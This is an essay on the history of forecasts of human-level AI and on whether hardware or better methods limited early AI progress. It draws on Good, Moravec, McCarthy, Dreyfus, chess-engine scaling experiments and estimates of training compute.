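The guess also had a condition that people who cite it tend to leave out. It applied only if someone built such a brain within the next hundred years, which he considered "odds on", meaning more likely than not. That left room for a nearly 50% chance that it would take longer or never happen.

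He listed arguments on both sides. The human cortex has an enormous number of neurons, and a chimpanzee has almost as many but cannot do science. On the other hand, he expected electronic parts to be small, cheap and perhaps a million times as fast as neurons within ten years. People can also choose intelligently which designs to keep, whereas natural evolution is blind and wasteful, and programs had already had some limited success. He was right about the speed, since by the late 1960s the fastest circuits on sale switched in about a billionth of a second, but no artificial brain followed.

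In 1962 Good guessed, "for what it is worth", that the intelligence explosion would come in 1978. That matched the date in his December 1958 lecture, when he had forecast one useful brain in twenty years. He now expected a machine that would design its successors and make giant strides in medicine every month. He had already believed in 1959 that the useful brain and the explosion would come close together.

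Good finished the first draft of the 1965 paper in April 1963 and the amended version in May 1964, according to a note of his quoted in flyingpenguin's *Good 1964*, so it followed the 1978 forecast by only a year or two. The paper said that an ultraintelligent machine was more probable than not before 2001. Anyone whose best guess was 1978 would have agreed, so this was not necessarily a retreat. But Good no longer named a year for the machine's arrival, and the new claim gave him up to 22 more years.

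By 1970 he had certainly moved the date. In his paper of that year he sorted computers into thirteen generations, the last five still to come, and expected an ultraintelligent machine "c. 1994 ± 10", a range that ends in 2004. His central date was now sixteen years later than in the lecture twelve years before, so the expected wait had grown by four years. He died in 2009, five years after the range ended.

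Nothing in late 2026 meets Good's definition of an ultraintelligent machine. The closest parallel to his argument is the use of AI in AI research. In a post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic (September 2026) said that its model Claude "leads" 26 percent of the company's AI research and development work, up from under 1 percent in February. People supervise that work, and Anthropic used its own models to produce the ratings, so outsiders can't simply accept the figure. It still suggests that Good was describing a real process, though his dates put it about fifty years too early.

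### What Moravec's million dollars bought

In 1976, Moravec estimated that a million of Digital's small LSI-11 computers with extra memory would match a brain, at a cost of a billion dollars. He expected that cost to fall to a million dollars by 1986, dropping a hundredfold in the first five years and tenfold in the next five.

The hundredfold fall did not happen. IBM's first personal computer, released in August 1981, cost $1,565 with 16 kilobytes of memory and ran at roughly a third of a MIPS. The expanded LSI-11 in Moravec's 1976 calculation had more than four times the memory for $1,000. This comparison is a little unfair to IBM because Moravec used a bulk price for bare circuit boards, while IBM's price included a case, a keyboard and the retailer's profit, but even allowing for that, buyers in 1981 were getting nowhere near a hundred times as much for their money.

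The Compaq Deskpro 386, one of the fastest personal computers of 1986, cost about $6,500 and ran at roughly 4 MIPS. A million dollars would have bought about 150 of them, or some 600 MIPS in total, while Moravec's forecast required about a million MIPS. Even at a tenth of the price, to allow for bulk buying and bare boards, a million dollars would have bought less than a hundredth of the computing power required.

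Computing reached Moravec's price of a million MIPS for a million dollars around 2000, when a $1,000 home computer ran at about 1,000 MIPS. The thousandfold improvement he forecast took about 24 years instead of ten. At the rate he considered ordinary, a factor of ten every five years, it would have taken fifteen, so his expectation of a price collapse explains only part of the error. Much of the rest comes from his overrating the LSI-11, which he used as his starting point.

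His second claim, that this much computing would put human equivalence within reach, was much less accurate. In 2000 anyone with a million dollars could have bought the hardware he had asked for, but nobody had a program that could use it to think like a person. Although "within reach" doesn't strictly mean that anyone would have written the program, he had argued that ample computing power would let researchers find the programs quickly, and he gave no separate estimate of how long that would take. His later estimate of the computing power needed was also a hundred times higher.

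Muehlhauser (2016), who also wrote the Open Philanthropy history, argues that it is probably easier to forecast what a technology will be able to do than how it will do it, and gives the amount of computing that a given sum will buy as an example. Moravec had an unusually regular trend to work with and still missed by 14 years, because he assumed that the trend was about to speed up. A forecast of machine intelligence from hardware also depends on the amount of computing and the time it takes to write the program, and an error in either of these or in the price moves the date.

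### How typical the optimists were

The famous forecasts come from a handful of people. Open Philanthropy found that the vast majority of early AI publications do not mention when human-level machines might arrive. Researchers who expected slow progress had less reason to write about it, and bold dates are easier to remember than cautious ones. Of the 65 individual forecasts in the collection, only five come from the earliest AI scientists before 1971.

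One sceptic was John Pierce, who directed research at Bell Laboratories. At a panel discussion in 1961, he described the limits of existing programs. McCarthy told him that his picture was static and partly out of date, and Pierce answered that he was "not at all converted". Minsky said he would bet that an IBM 704 with the right program could read printed letters faster than a person. Pierce asked how long he would have to wait and whether he would live that long.

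Claude Shannon, who had helped to propose the Dartmouth meeting, was on the same panel. A colleague had once drawn up a chart of scientists, with those who thought of computers as glorified slide rules on the right and those who thought computers were already close to thinking on the left, and had put Shannon slightly left of centre. Shannon made several dated forecasts in 1961 and 1963, and they have aged better than Simon's:

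- Within a decade, new components would shrink transistor circuits about as much as transistors had shrunk vacuum-tube ones. Integrated circuits did so.
- The next ten or twenty years would bring remarkable advances in heuristic programming. By 1983 a chess machine had reached master strength, and companies were starting to use programs built on experts' rules.
- Simulated nerve networks would produce nothing spectacular for a decade or two, unless there was a breakthrough in knowledge of the brain. They did not revive until the mid-1980s.

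Shannon added that machines smarter than people were "a long way in the future," if they ever came. He gave no year, which is one reason people rarely quote him as a forecaster.

People outside AI laboratories were optimistic too. In 1964 Theodore Gordon and Olaf Helmer of RAND published *Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study*, which used the Delphi method. Panel members answer questions separately, see a summary of everyone's answers and reasons, and can then revise their answers over several rounds. This is meant to stop the most senior or talkative person from deciding the result. Asked when a machine would understand standard intelligence tests well enough to score above 150, the panel gave a median answer of 1990.

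In 2023 Eka Roivainen, a Finnish psychologist, reported in *Scientific American* that ChatGPT had scored 155 on the verbal parts of a standard test. This met about half of the RAND panel's condition, roughly 33 years late. He also found that ChatGPT failed easy riddles, such as one asking for the first name of the father of Sebastian's children. In 1964 it was reasonable to expect a machine with such a score to have ordinary good sense too, because people with such scores usually do.

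The best evidence of what AI researchers themselves expected is a 1972 survey by Donald Michie. He asked 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near the field when they thought computers would show intelligence at the adult human level. Firschein, Fischler and colleagues present his results most clearly in *Forecasting and assessing the impact of artificial intelligence on society* (1973).

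| Answer | Share of respondents | Years implied |
|---|---|---|
| within 20 years | 27 percent | by 1992 |
| 20 to 50 years | 32 percent | 1992 to 2022 |
| more than 50 years | 42 percent | after 2022 |

The percentages add up to 101 because of rounding. More than a quarter of the respondents were as optimistic as Simon had been in 1960, but the largest group expected to wait more than 50 years. If the middle group's expected dates were spread evenly, the median forecast was around 2014. So far, the respondents who said more than 50 years have been right. Michie does not seem to have asked how sure they were, so we can't tell whether the optimists thought 1992 was likely or just more plausible than the other two answers.

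By the time of the 1972 survey, many researchers had already run into the difficulties that Lighthill described the next year. Nobody surveyed them in 1960, when confidence was probably higher. Moravec wrote in 1988 that when McCarthy started the Stanford project in 1963, he aimed to have a fully intelligent machine within ten years, which seemed plausible at the time. McCarthy said in 2006 that AI had been harder than he and the others at Dartmouth had thought. The founders' optimism may therefore have been typical of the field in its first ten years and unusual afterwards.

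Firschein and colleagues, who worked at Lockheed and at the institute that built Shakey, ran their own Delphi study, asking AI experts when particular products would exist as prototypes and when they would go on sale. They began their summary by saying that machines were "still remote" from intelligence comparable to human thought. *Life* had printed its article about Shakey less than three years before.

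### Whether experts did any better

In 2012 Armstrong and Sotala, of the Future of Humanity Institute and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, analysed 95 forecasts of when AI would arrive. The most common kind put it 15 to 25 years ahead. Five of the eleven forecasts in the table at the start of this section fall in that range, though three of them are Good's. Forecasters may favour such dates because they are close enough to justify working on the problem and far enough away that nobody will check them soon, but this is a guess about their motives.

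They also reported that experts' forecasts looked the same as everyone else's, and many people have repeated this as proof that AI researchers know nothing special about the future of their field. The finding came from a misread spreadsheet, as Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, discovered. The data had no column for experts. It had a column for how each person had arrived at a date, and one of the possible entries was "expert authority", which covered experts who gave no reasons and other people who relied on experts. Good and Moravec each appear on both sides of the comparison, because they gave reasons on some occasions and not on others. Darrach, the *Life* journalist, is among the "experts". Armstrong and Sotala accepted the correction, and Armstrong sorted the forecasts again:

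| Group | Arrival in 10 to 25 years | Arrival in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers on artificial general intelligence | 54 percent | 8 percent |
| Other AI researchers | 27 percent | 23 percent |
| Futurists | 47 percent | 20 percent |
| Everyone else | 13 percent | 50 percent |

People who work on artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can handle any intellectual task, were twice as likely as other AI researchers to expect it in 10 to 25 years. That may be because they know more, but people who think it is close are also more likely to spend their careers on it. Armstrong called the data "incredibly sparse". The new figures show that the groups differ, but not which of them is right.

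Forecasts of particular milestones are easier to check. In 2016 researchers asked AI experts for the years by which various milestones would have a 10, 50 and 90 percent chance of being feasible. Michie's survey lacked this information. Levermore (2023) compared the answers with what had happened and judged that text generation and programming had advanced faster than the experts expected, while game playing and robotics had advanced more slowly. Overall, he took the result as slight evidence that experts can tell which areas will advance fastest.

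Experts still disagree with some of the companies building AI about how close human-level machines are. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, June 2026) asked a panel when most of its members would agree that artificial general intelligence existed. The median expert gave an 80 percent chance that this would happen before 2100 and, if it did, named 2050. Under the survey's strict definition, a system had to beat nine out of ten professionals in every occupation that is mainly not physical. The institute thinks recent test results show that the median expert is substantially underestimating progress, whereas Simon and Good overestimated it.

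## Was the obstacle hardware or understanding?

The computing power Moravec had asked for arrived, but no program could use it to think. This would not have surprised John McCarthy, who directed the Stanford laboratory where Moravec was a graduate student and wrote objections to Moravec's essay within three weeks of its date. Researchers still disagree along much the same lines.

### The essay and the reply

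Moravec blamed AI's slow progress on a lack of processing power, arguing that there were already "known brute force solutions to most AI problems". He compared researchers using slow machines to Samuel Langley, whose steam-powered aircraft had too little power for their weight.

Moravec thought his colleagues avoided the subject partly out of wishful thinking and partly for fear of losing grants if AI looked impractical on existing machines. He also accused them of snobbery, saying that many leading figures wanted AI to resemble theoretical physics, where someone finds the laws and the engineering follows. He wondered what would have become of space travel if Goddard and von Braun had looked for the universal laws of rocket construction before building any rockets. He was guessing at the motives of people senior to him, so these claims are hard to check.

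A fast machine still needs a program, and Moravec expected the programs to come fairly easily because evolution had produced intelligence more than once. The last common ancestor of people and octopuses was a tiny animal with a simple net of nerves, yet an octopus in a Jacques Cousteau film pulled the cork from a container and ate the lobster inside. Moravec (1978), in *The Endless Frontier and The Thinking Machine*, added a timetable. Evolution took about 300 million years to get from the first neurons to worms, about 300 million more to reach simple vertebrates, and about 300 million more to reach people. Engineers had electronic switches by 1920 and computers by 1950, and he thought they would have semi-intelligent machines by 1980 and truly smart ones by 2010. But he chose the milestones himself, and there is no reason why one stage of animal evolution should equal thirty years of engineering.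 The octopus is better evidence, but evolution tested an enormous number of animals to produce it, which suggests that a very large search can find intelligence and that such a search needs fast machines.

In *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976), McCarthy called the statement about brute-force solutions "simply false". He saw no guarantee that the current ideas in AI would produce human-level intelligence or vision even on computers a billion times as powerful, a thousand times the increase Moravec wanted. He also thought that existing computers could reach human-level intelligence, and perhaps human-level vision, if they were programmed well enough. These opinions are consistent if AI lacked the right ideas and those ideas would need much less computing.

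McCarthy then proposed a test based on Moravec's own figures. With a thousand operations for each million-point picture, and 160 seconds for each operation on a KA10, one picture takes

1,000 × 160 = 160,000 seconds,

or a little under two days. Moravec's 1.6-million-fold gap between the KA10 and human vision is the same figure in another form, since the eye takes a tenth of a second over a picture. A slow computer does the same calculation as a fast one and finishes later, so anyone who knew how to solve vision by brute force could show it on one picture. McCarthy pointed out that Moravec had already used several times that much computer time, and that the KL10 should finish in 32,000 seconds, about nine hours.

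This was a good reply to the claim that people knew the solutions, since Moravec could name a few operations but nobody could list the thousand that the cortex was supposed to perform. It is a weaker argument that speed didn't matter, because researchers would have had to try many combinations of operations on many pictures to find the right ones. One trial on thirty pictures, about the number Moravec used to judge changes to his own program, would have occupied a KA10 for 56 days.

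McCarthy conceded that the shortest path to AI "may well include" Moravec's million-fold increase in computing power. He did not think it was enough, or that it was strictly necessary.

McCarthy held this view for the rest of his career. In *WHAT IS ARTIFICIAL INTELLIGENCE?* (2007), he wrote that the computers of thirty years earlier were fast enough "if only we knew how to program them". He argued that whenever a computer needs a great deal of computation to do as well as a person, its programmers don't understand how to do the task efficiently. His example was chess programs. He complained that companies had turned chess research into a competition, and compared this to geneticists after 1910 organising fruit fly races and breeding flies to win them.

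No number of failures could refute McCarthy's view, which only a finished program could confirm. His view also assumes that an efficient method exists for everything people do. In 1976 he had correctly argued that engineers can reach designs that evolution cannot, but this doesn't establish how much computing the better designs would save.

### Dreyfus and Minsky

Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher who taught at MIT in the 1960s, thought the programs lacked something that faster computers would not supply. He made the case in *What Computers Can't Do* (1972) and revised the book twice. The last version (Dreyfus 1992) divides AI's first decade into work on simulating thought, from 1957 to 1962, and work on programs that handled meaning, from 1962 to 1967. In both periods he saw an early success that people mistook for the start of steady progress, a mistake he compared to climbing a tree and claiming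 to be on the way to the moon.

According to Dreyfus, the programs applied explicit rules to separate facts, while people rely on a sense of the whole situation that they could never fully write down. Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, a critic of machine translation, gave an example in 1960: "The box was in the pen." A reader knows at once that the pen is a child's playpen. A programmer can add a rule about the sizes of boxes and pens, but then needs another rule for when size matters, and another for stories about giants. If the list of rules never ends, a faster computer doesn't solve the problem by getting through them sooner.

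Dreyfus's argument applies to McCarthy as much as to Moravec, because McCarthy wanted to write down common-sense facts in the language of mathematical logic. Dreyfus has been largely right about hand-written rules. The programs that now hold conversations learned from examples instead. He was wrong to expect so little of chess programs, and MacHack beat him in 1967. In the 1992 edition he granted that neural networks escaped many of his objections, but doubted that they would generalise as people do without something like a human body and human needs. Language models do much of what he thought required a human-like body and needs, though they have neither.

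Minsky disagreed with Dreyfus about whether machines could think, but neither thought speed was the main obstacle. *Artificial Intelligence, Language, and the Study of Knowledge*, a paper from the MIT laboratory that Minsky and Papert had led, contrasts two strategies. The "Power strategy" is to seek a general increase in computational power, from new kinds of computer or from better all-purpose methods of search and deduction. The "Knowledge strategy", which the MIT group favoured, is to seek better ways to express, recognise and use many particular kinds of knowledge.

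In 1968 Minsky guessed that a machine would need about a hundred thousand pieces of knowledge to behave sensibly in ordinary situations, and that a million, if well organised, should be enough for a very great intelligence. Readers who disagreed, he said, could multiply by ten. At 300 bits each, a million facts take up 300 million bits, about thirty times the KA10's main memory. A single disk pack for IBM's 3330 drive, on sale from 1970, held more than 600 million bits. If Minsky was right, enough storage for a very great intelligence was on sale in the early 1970s.

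Douglas Lenat, who had written AM and EURISKO, tried this from 1984 with Cyc, a project whose staff typed in common-sense knowledge by hand. By 1995 they had entered about a million statements. Cyc did not become a great intelligence, and in 2007 McCarthy called its collection of facts "large but spotty". Either a million was far too few, or the organisation that Minsky had taken for granted was the hard part.

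### Modern chess programs on old computers

In *Measuring hardware overhang*, Hippke (2020) ran modern chess programs at the speeds of older computers. Hardware overhang is a situation in which computers are already powerful enough for a task and only the methods are lacking.

He used Stockfish 8, a 2016 program that is one of the strongest conventional chess programs. He limited the number of positions it could examine and had it play about 10,000 games against slower versions of itself and older programs. From the results he worked out how its rating fell as computing power decreased. Stockfish reached Kasparov's level, a rating of about 2,850, at 68 MIPS. A good desktop computer from 1994 ran at about 70 MIPS, whereas Moravec had rated Deep Blue's chess chips as equivalent to 3 million MIPS.

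In *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* (2021), Hippke repeated the work using a published rating list and speeds measured with Stockfish itself. The rows here are a selection from his results.

| Positions examined per move | Rating |
|---|---|
| 17.5 million | 3,302 |
| 1.1 million | 3,205 |
| 137,000 | 2,977 |
| 68,000 | 2,802 |
| 17,000 | 2,439 |
| 4,300 | 1,903 |

By interpolation, Stockfish needs to examine about 83,000 positions a move to match Kasparov. Deep Blue examined 36 billion, more than 400,000 times as many. Hippke revised his estimate of when a home computer running Stockfish could have matched Kasparov from 1994 to 1997, and noted that commercial chess programs for home computers reached this level only around 2006. He concluded that better methods had contributed as much as about ten years of hardware progress.

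The speeds he lists imply an earlier date than 1997. Stockfish on a 386 computer from 1989 examined about 1,000 positions a second, so it needed 83 seconds for 83,000, well within the three minutes of a tournament move. A KA10, with about a tenth of the 386's speed, would have examined perhaps 18,000 positions in three minutes. That gives a rating of about 2,440, which is master strength, compared with 1,450 for MacHack in 1967. No real program played that well until the mid-1980s. On this rough calculation, someone with today's knowledge of chess programming could have run a master-level program on an ordinary laboratory machine ten or fifteen years early.

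There are reasons to lower this estimate. Ratings on computer chess lists don't match human ratings exactly. Hippke also gave Stockfish a gigabyte of memory, which he admitted in a comment was "almost unheard of" when the 486 was new. In the forum discussion *Stockfish bench in i486 & Pentium 75mhz !*, people remembered 4 to 8 megabytes. The KA10 had about 1.2 megabytes, so Stockfish might not have fitted without a rewrite.

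MacHack examined about 1,800 positions in three minutes. At the bottom of the table, Stockfish loses over 300 rating points when its allowance falls from 8,500 positions to 4,300. If its rating kept falling at that rate, it would play at about 1,500 with MacHack's allowance, hardly better than MacHack. Hippke noticed the same narrowing of the gap and wrote that a very slow machine can't do much whatever the method. Most of the progress in chess programming over fifty years seems to have gone into making good use of a larger search.

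The reverse experiment, in *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware*, ran an old program called Rebel 6 on a modern computer. Rebel 6 lost all 1,000 games to Stockfish. The modern computer didn't make it competitive, though losing every game can't show how large the gap was.

Hippke also found that chess programs built on neural networks are less suited to slow machines. Leela Chess Zero, for example, needed about twice as much computing as Stockfish to reach a rating of 3,000, and some networks would not fit in an old machine's memory. He warned against assuming that the chess results apply elsewhere, since no program, however good, could run a self-driving car on an Atari.

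### Neural networks on slow machines

Hackaday's *Training A Transformer With 1970s-era Technology* (March 2026) reported a similar experiment with a transformer, the type of neural network behind today's language models. For each part of its output, a transformer learns how much weight to give each part of the input. dbrll's *ATTN/11* describes one with 1,216 adjustable numbers that trains on a PDP-11/34A, a small 1970s computer from Digital. It learns to reverse a row of eight digits. Each digit's new place depends only on its position in the row, so the network must learn to look at the last place when it writes the first, and so on.

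The first version, in Fortran, would have taken about six and a half hours to train on the PDP-11, and perhaps a week on an IBM 1130 from 1965. The programmer then let some parts of the network change faster than others during training, which cut the estimate to two and a half hours. The final version uses machine instructions and whole-number arithmetic, and looks up exponentials in a table of 256 values instead of calculating them. It trains in five and a half minutes and occupies 19.2 kilobytes. Better programming and tuning made training about seventy times as fast on the same machine.

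An earlier program by the same person used backpropagation to learn the "exactly one of two" problem, which a one-layer perceptron cannot solve, on the IBM 1130 and on a PDP-11 from 1970. So computers that could train a network with more than one layer were already in use around the time Minsky and Papert published their proof, and only the method was missing.

This does support McCarthy, but a network that reverses eight digits would have impressed nobody in 1976, because a programmer could do the same in a few lines of code. Google researchers designed the transformer in 2017 and showed its value by training it on millions of translated sentences. Training the larger version took three and a half days on eight graphics processors. The PDP-11's programmer already knew the design was worth implementing, tested the arithmetic on a modern computer, and had help from AI tools.

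A better test uses a task that people cared about. In 1989 Yann LeCun and his colleagues at Bell Laboratories trained a network to read handwritten digits from envelopes. Training took three days on a workstation of about 10 MIPS, so a KA10 could have done it in about a month. In 2022 Andrej Karpathy, a former head of AI at Tesla, repeated the experiment on a laptop in about 90 seconds. He then applied training methods from the intervening 33 years, without enlarging the network or adding to its 7,291 training images, though he trained it for longer. The error rate fell from about 4 percent to 1.6 percent. To do much better, he needed more images and a bigger network. Later ideas therefore removed about 60 percent of the errors on a problem of 1989 size, which is a useful improvement but far from a fundamental change in what the network could do.

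### What training costs

The gap between old computers and the task is much larger for the systems that made AI famous. The next table divides the number of operations used in training by the Cray-1's peak speed of 160 million FLOP/s. The figures for the three later systems are estimates published by the research institute Epoch AI or consistent with its estimates.

| System | What it does | Training compute | Time on a Cray-1 |
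|---|---|---|---|
| LeCun's network, 1989 | reads handwritten digits | 6 × 10¹⁰ FLOP | 6 minutes |
| AlexNet, 2012 | names the main object in a photograph | 5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP | 100 years |
| GPT-3, 2020 | writes text | 3 × 10²³ FLOP | 60 million years |
| GPT-4, 2023 | answers questions, writes programs | 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 4 billion years |

OpenAI has not published the figure for GPT-4, but an error of a factor of two or three would not change the conclusion. Four billion years is nearly the age of the Earth, and the estimate is optimistic because the Cray-1 rarely ran at its peak speed and its 8 megabytes of memory could not have held the model. Some later training runs were larger than GPT-4's.

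The first row counts against Moravec. In 1976 the fastest computer in the world could have trained a useful handwriting recognition program in minutes, and an ordinary laboratory machine could have done it in weeks. No one did, because no one knew how. For the second row, knowing how would not have been enough.

AlexNet also provides a rough answer to McCarthy's challenge. Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton, at the University of Toronto, trained it on 1.2 million labelled photographs. It does about 700 million multiplications, each with an addition, to name the object in a new picture. If a KA10 needed ten instructions for each pair, it could process a picture in about two hours. AlexNet's pictures have only about 50,000 points, and the work grows roughly in proportion to the number of points. A picture of a million points would take the KA10 about 140,000 seconds, coincidentally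 close to McCarthy's 160,000.

So McCarthy was right that a 1976 computer with the right program could have recognised things in a photograph in a day or two. But such a program, AlexNet, consists mostly of 60 million numbers produced by training. Training went through the 1.2 million pictures about 90 times, and each picture took about three times as much computation in training as in recognition. By the same reckoning, training AlexNet would have taken the KA10 over 70,000 years.

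Less ambitious language models would have been within a supercomputer's reach. In 2023 Ronen Eldan and Yuanzhi Li, of Microsoft Research, showed that models with fewer than 10 million connections can write short, fluent children's stories. A common rule of thumb is that training takes about 6 FLOP per connection for each token of text. For a model of 1 million connections and 500 million tokens, this makes

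6 × 1 million × 500 million = 3 × 10¹⁵ FLOP,

or about seven months of a Cray-1 at full speed. Someone with a $10 million machine to spare could have made a computer write very simple stories in the late 1970s. They would also have needed the text. Eldan and Li had theirs written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, to keep the vocabulary to words that a small child knows.

### How fast the methods have improved

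Researchers measure progress in methods by how much less computing a newer method needs to match an old result. In 2020 Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown, of OpenAI, found that training a network to AlexNet's accuracy took 44 times less computing in 2019 than in 2012, which means the computing needed halved every sixteen months. For language models, Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that it had halved about every eight months since 2012, though the data were compatible with anything from five to fourteen months.

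If the computing needed to train a model as good as GPT-4 halves every eight months, it has by now fallen to about a fortieth of the original amount, and the Cray-1 would finish in 100 million years. If it halves every five months, the Cray-1 would take about 10 million years, and if every fourteen, nearly 500 million. Finishing in one year would require methods four billion times as efficient as the original ones, or 32 halvings, which would take 21 years at the eight-month rate if there were no other obstacle. Memory would probably be one, because the Cray-1's 8 megabytes is only about a fiftieth of what Good estimated a person learns in a lifetime.

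Epoch has also estimated that the computing used to train the largest language models grew four- to fivefold a year in the same period. Halving the computing needed every eight months makes methods nearly three times as efficient each year. If the two gains simply multiply, bigger computers account for somewhat more than half of the progress and better methods for the rest.

But gains from hardware and from better algorithms don't simply multiply. In 2025 Hans Gundlach and colleagues, mostly at MIT, separately tested the main improvements in language models between 2012 and 2023 on small models. Earlier work had put the total gain in efficiency at about 22,000 times. The small experiments, together with results from other papers, accounted for less than a hundredfold. Much of the remainder came from the switch to transformers from an older kind of network, the LSTM. The transformer's advantage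 grows with the amount of computing, so it barely shows up in small models.

If this is right, better methods would have done much less for someone with a small computer than the usual estimates suggest, as with Stockfish at 1,800 positions a move. The result depends on extrapolating from the model sizes the team could train. Other evidence points to faster progress on small models. In a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed standard, the best time on the same eight chips fell from 45 minutes in May 2024 to under three minutes by the middle of 2025. The contestants were tuning for one target and could test an idea within minutes.

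### Methods come from experiments

The speed of that contest explains why it is so hard to divide the credit between hardware and understanding. Much of the chess knowledge in Stockfish, for example, came from using large amounts of computer time. According to Hippke, its developers check changes by playing thousands of very fast games, with about 30 seconds of thinking in each. A modern processor core examines about 2 million positions a second, or 60 million in such a game. At 100 positions a second, a KA10 would have needed a week for one game and nineteen years for a thousand. A programmer in 1976 could have used shorter games and accepted less reliable results, but could not have found many small improvements that way.

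Some good ideas existed before anyone could use them much. Paul Werbos described how to train networks with several layers in his Harvard thesis in 1974, but the method became popular only after David Rumelhart, Hinton and Ronald Williams published it in 1986. The idea was in print and computers could already run small tests of it, so neither hardware nor understanding in the ordinary sense accounts for the twelve-year delay. Most researchers had stopped looking at neural networks. They might have looked again sooner if a network had done something remarkable, but that required computing power they didn't have.

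Moravec thought that the history of the field showed hardware to be the obstacle. By his account, ordinary computers became a hundred thousand times as powerful for the same money between 1960 and 1990, but the power available to a single AI program stayed at about 1 MIPS. As prices fell, laboratories bought cheaper computers and shared them out among more people. By the mid-1980s a typical researcher had a $10,000 workstation that was no faster than the old PDP-10. He put this down mainly to money, but also to habit and to a "lingering opinion" that the early machines should have been enough. After 1990 the power available to AI programs doubled every year, reaching 1,000 MIPS in 2000, according to *AI's Sudden Boil*, a note to one of his charts. Programs then began to read text, transcribe speech and steer vans along motorways. The program that settled the Robbins problem in 1996 ran for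 five weeks at 50 MIPS, and at 1 MIPS it would have needed nearly five years.

Chess was his main exception, because computer companies lent chess programmers their best machines for the publicity, and chess was also where progress had been steadiest. This suggests that hardware mattered, but chess would probably have done better than other fields even on equal machines, because it has exact rules, a score that everyone accepts and a method that turns speed directly into strength. During the thirty years at 1 MIPS, researchers also went from the Logic Theorist to Harpy and backpropagation. Since the speed of their machines hardly changed, those advances must have come from better ideas.

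### Sutton's essay and the critics of scaling

Moravec's opinion has become respectable. In his short 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*, Richard Sutton, a reinforcement learning researcher at the University of Alberta, argued that the main lesson of seventy years of AI is that general methods that make use of more computation win in the end, by a large margin. Researchers keep building their own knowledge of chess, speech or vision into programs. This helps at first and satisfies the researchers, but the programs stop improving, and then a simpler method on a bigger computer overtakes them. Sutton named search and learning as the two methods that seem to keep improving with more computation.

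He did not claim that hardware alone is enough, and someone still has to discover the general method. Rodney Brooks, a roboticist formerly at MIT, replied within days that people had put a good deal of their own knowledge into the successful programs. Networks such as AlexNet, for instance, apply the same small detectors all over a picture because their designers knew that an object stays the same when it moves. A network without this feature needs many more examples to learn that fact.

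Researchers now disagree about whether more computing, with roughly the present methods, will lead to machines that match people in everything. In a March 2025 survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, 76 percent of respondents thought this unlikely or very unlikely. Most of the 475 respondents were academics, who cannot run the largest experiments, and AI systems have improved greatly since they answered. LeCun has said for years that language models will not reach human-level intelligence at any size, because text contains too little about the physical world. His objection partly resembles Dreyfus's argument that intelligence requires a body.

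Sutton is now among the doubters. In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in September 2025, he said that language models learn to imitate what people write and do not learn from the consequences of their own actions. He expected systems that learn from those consequences to overtake them. He sees no conflict with his essay, because he considers human text a form of human knowledge that will run out.

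Two months later, Sutskever, who had left OpenAI in 2024 to start his own company, told Patel that the field was returning from an age of scaling to an age of research. He thought a laboratory could test a new idea without the largest computers, and mentioned that AlexNet had needed only two graphics processors. They cost about $500 each and together had the peak speed of about 20,000 Cray-1s.
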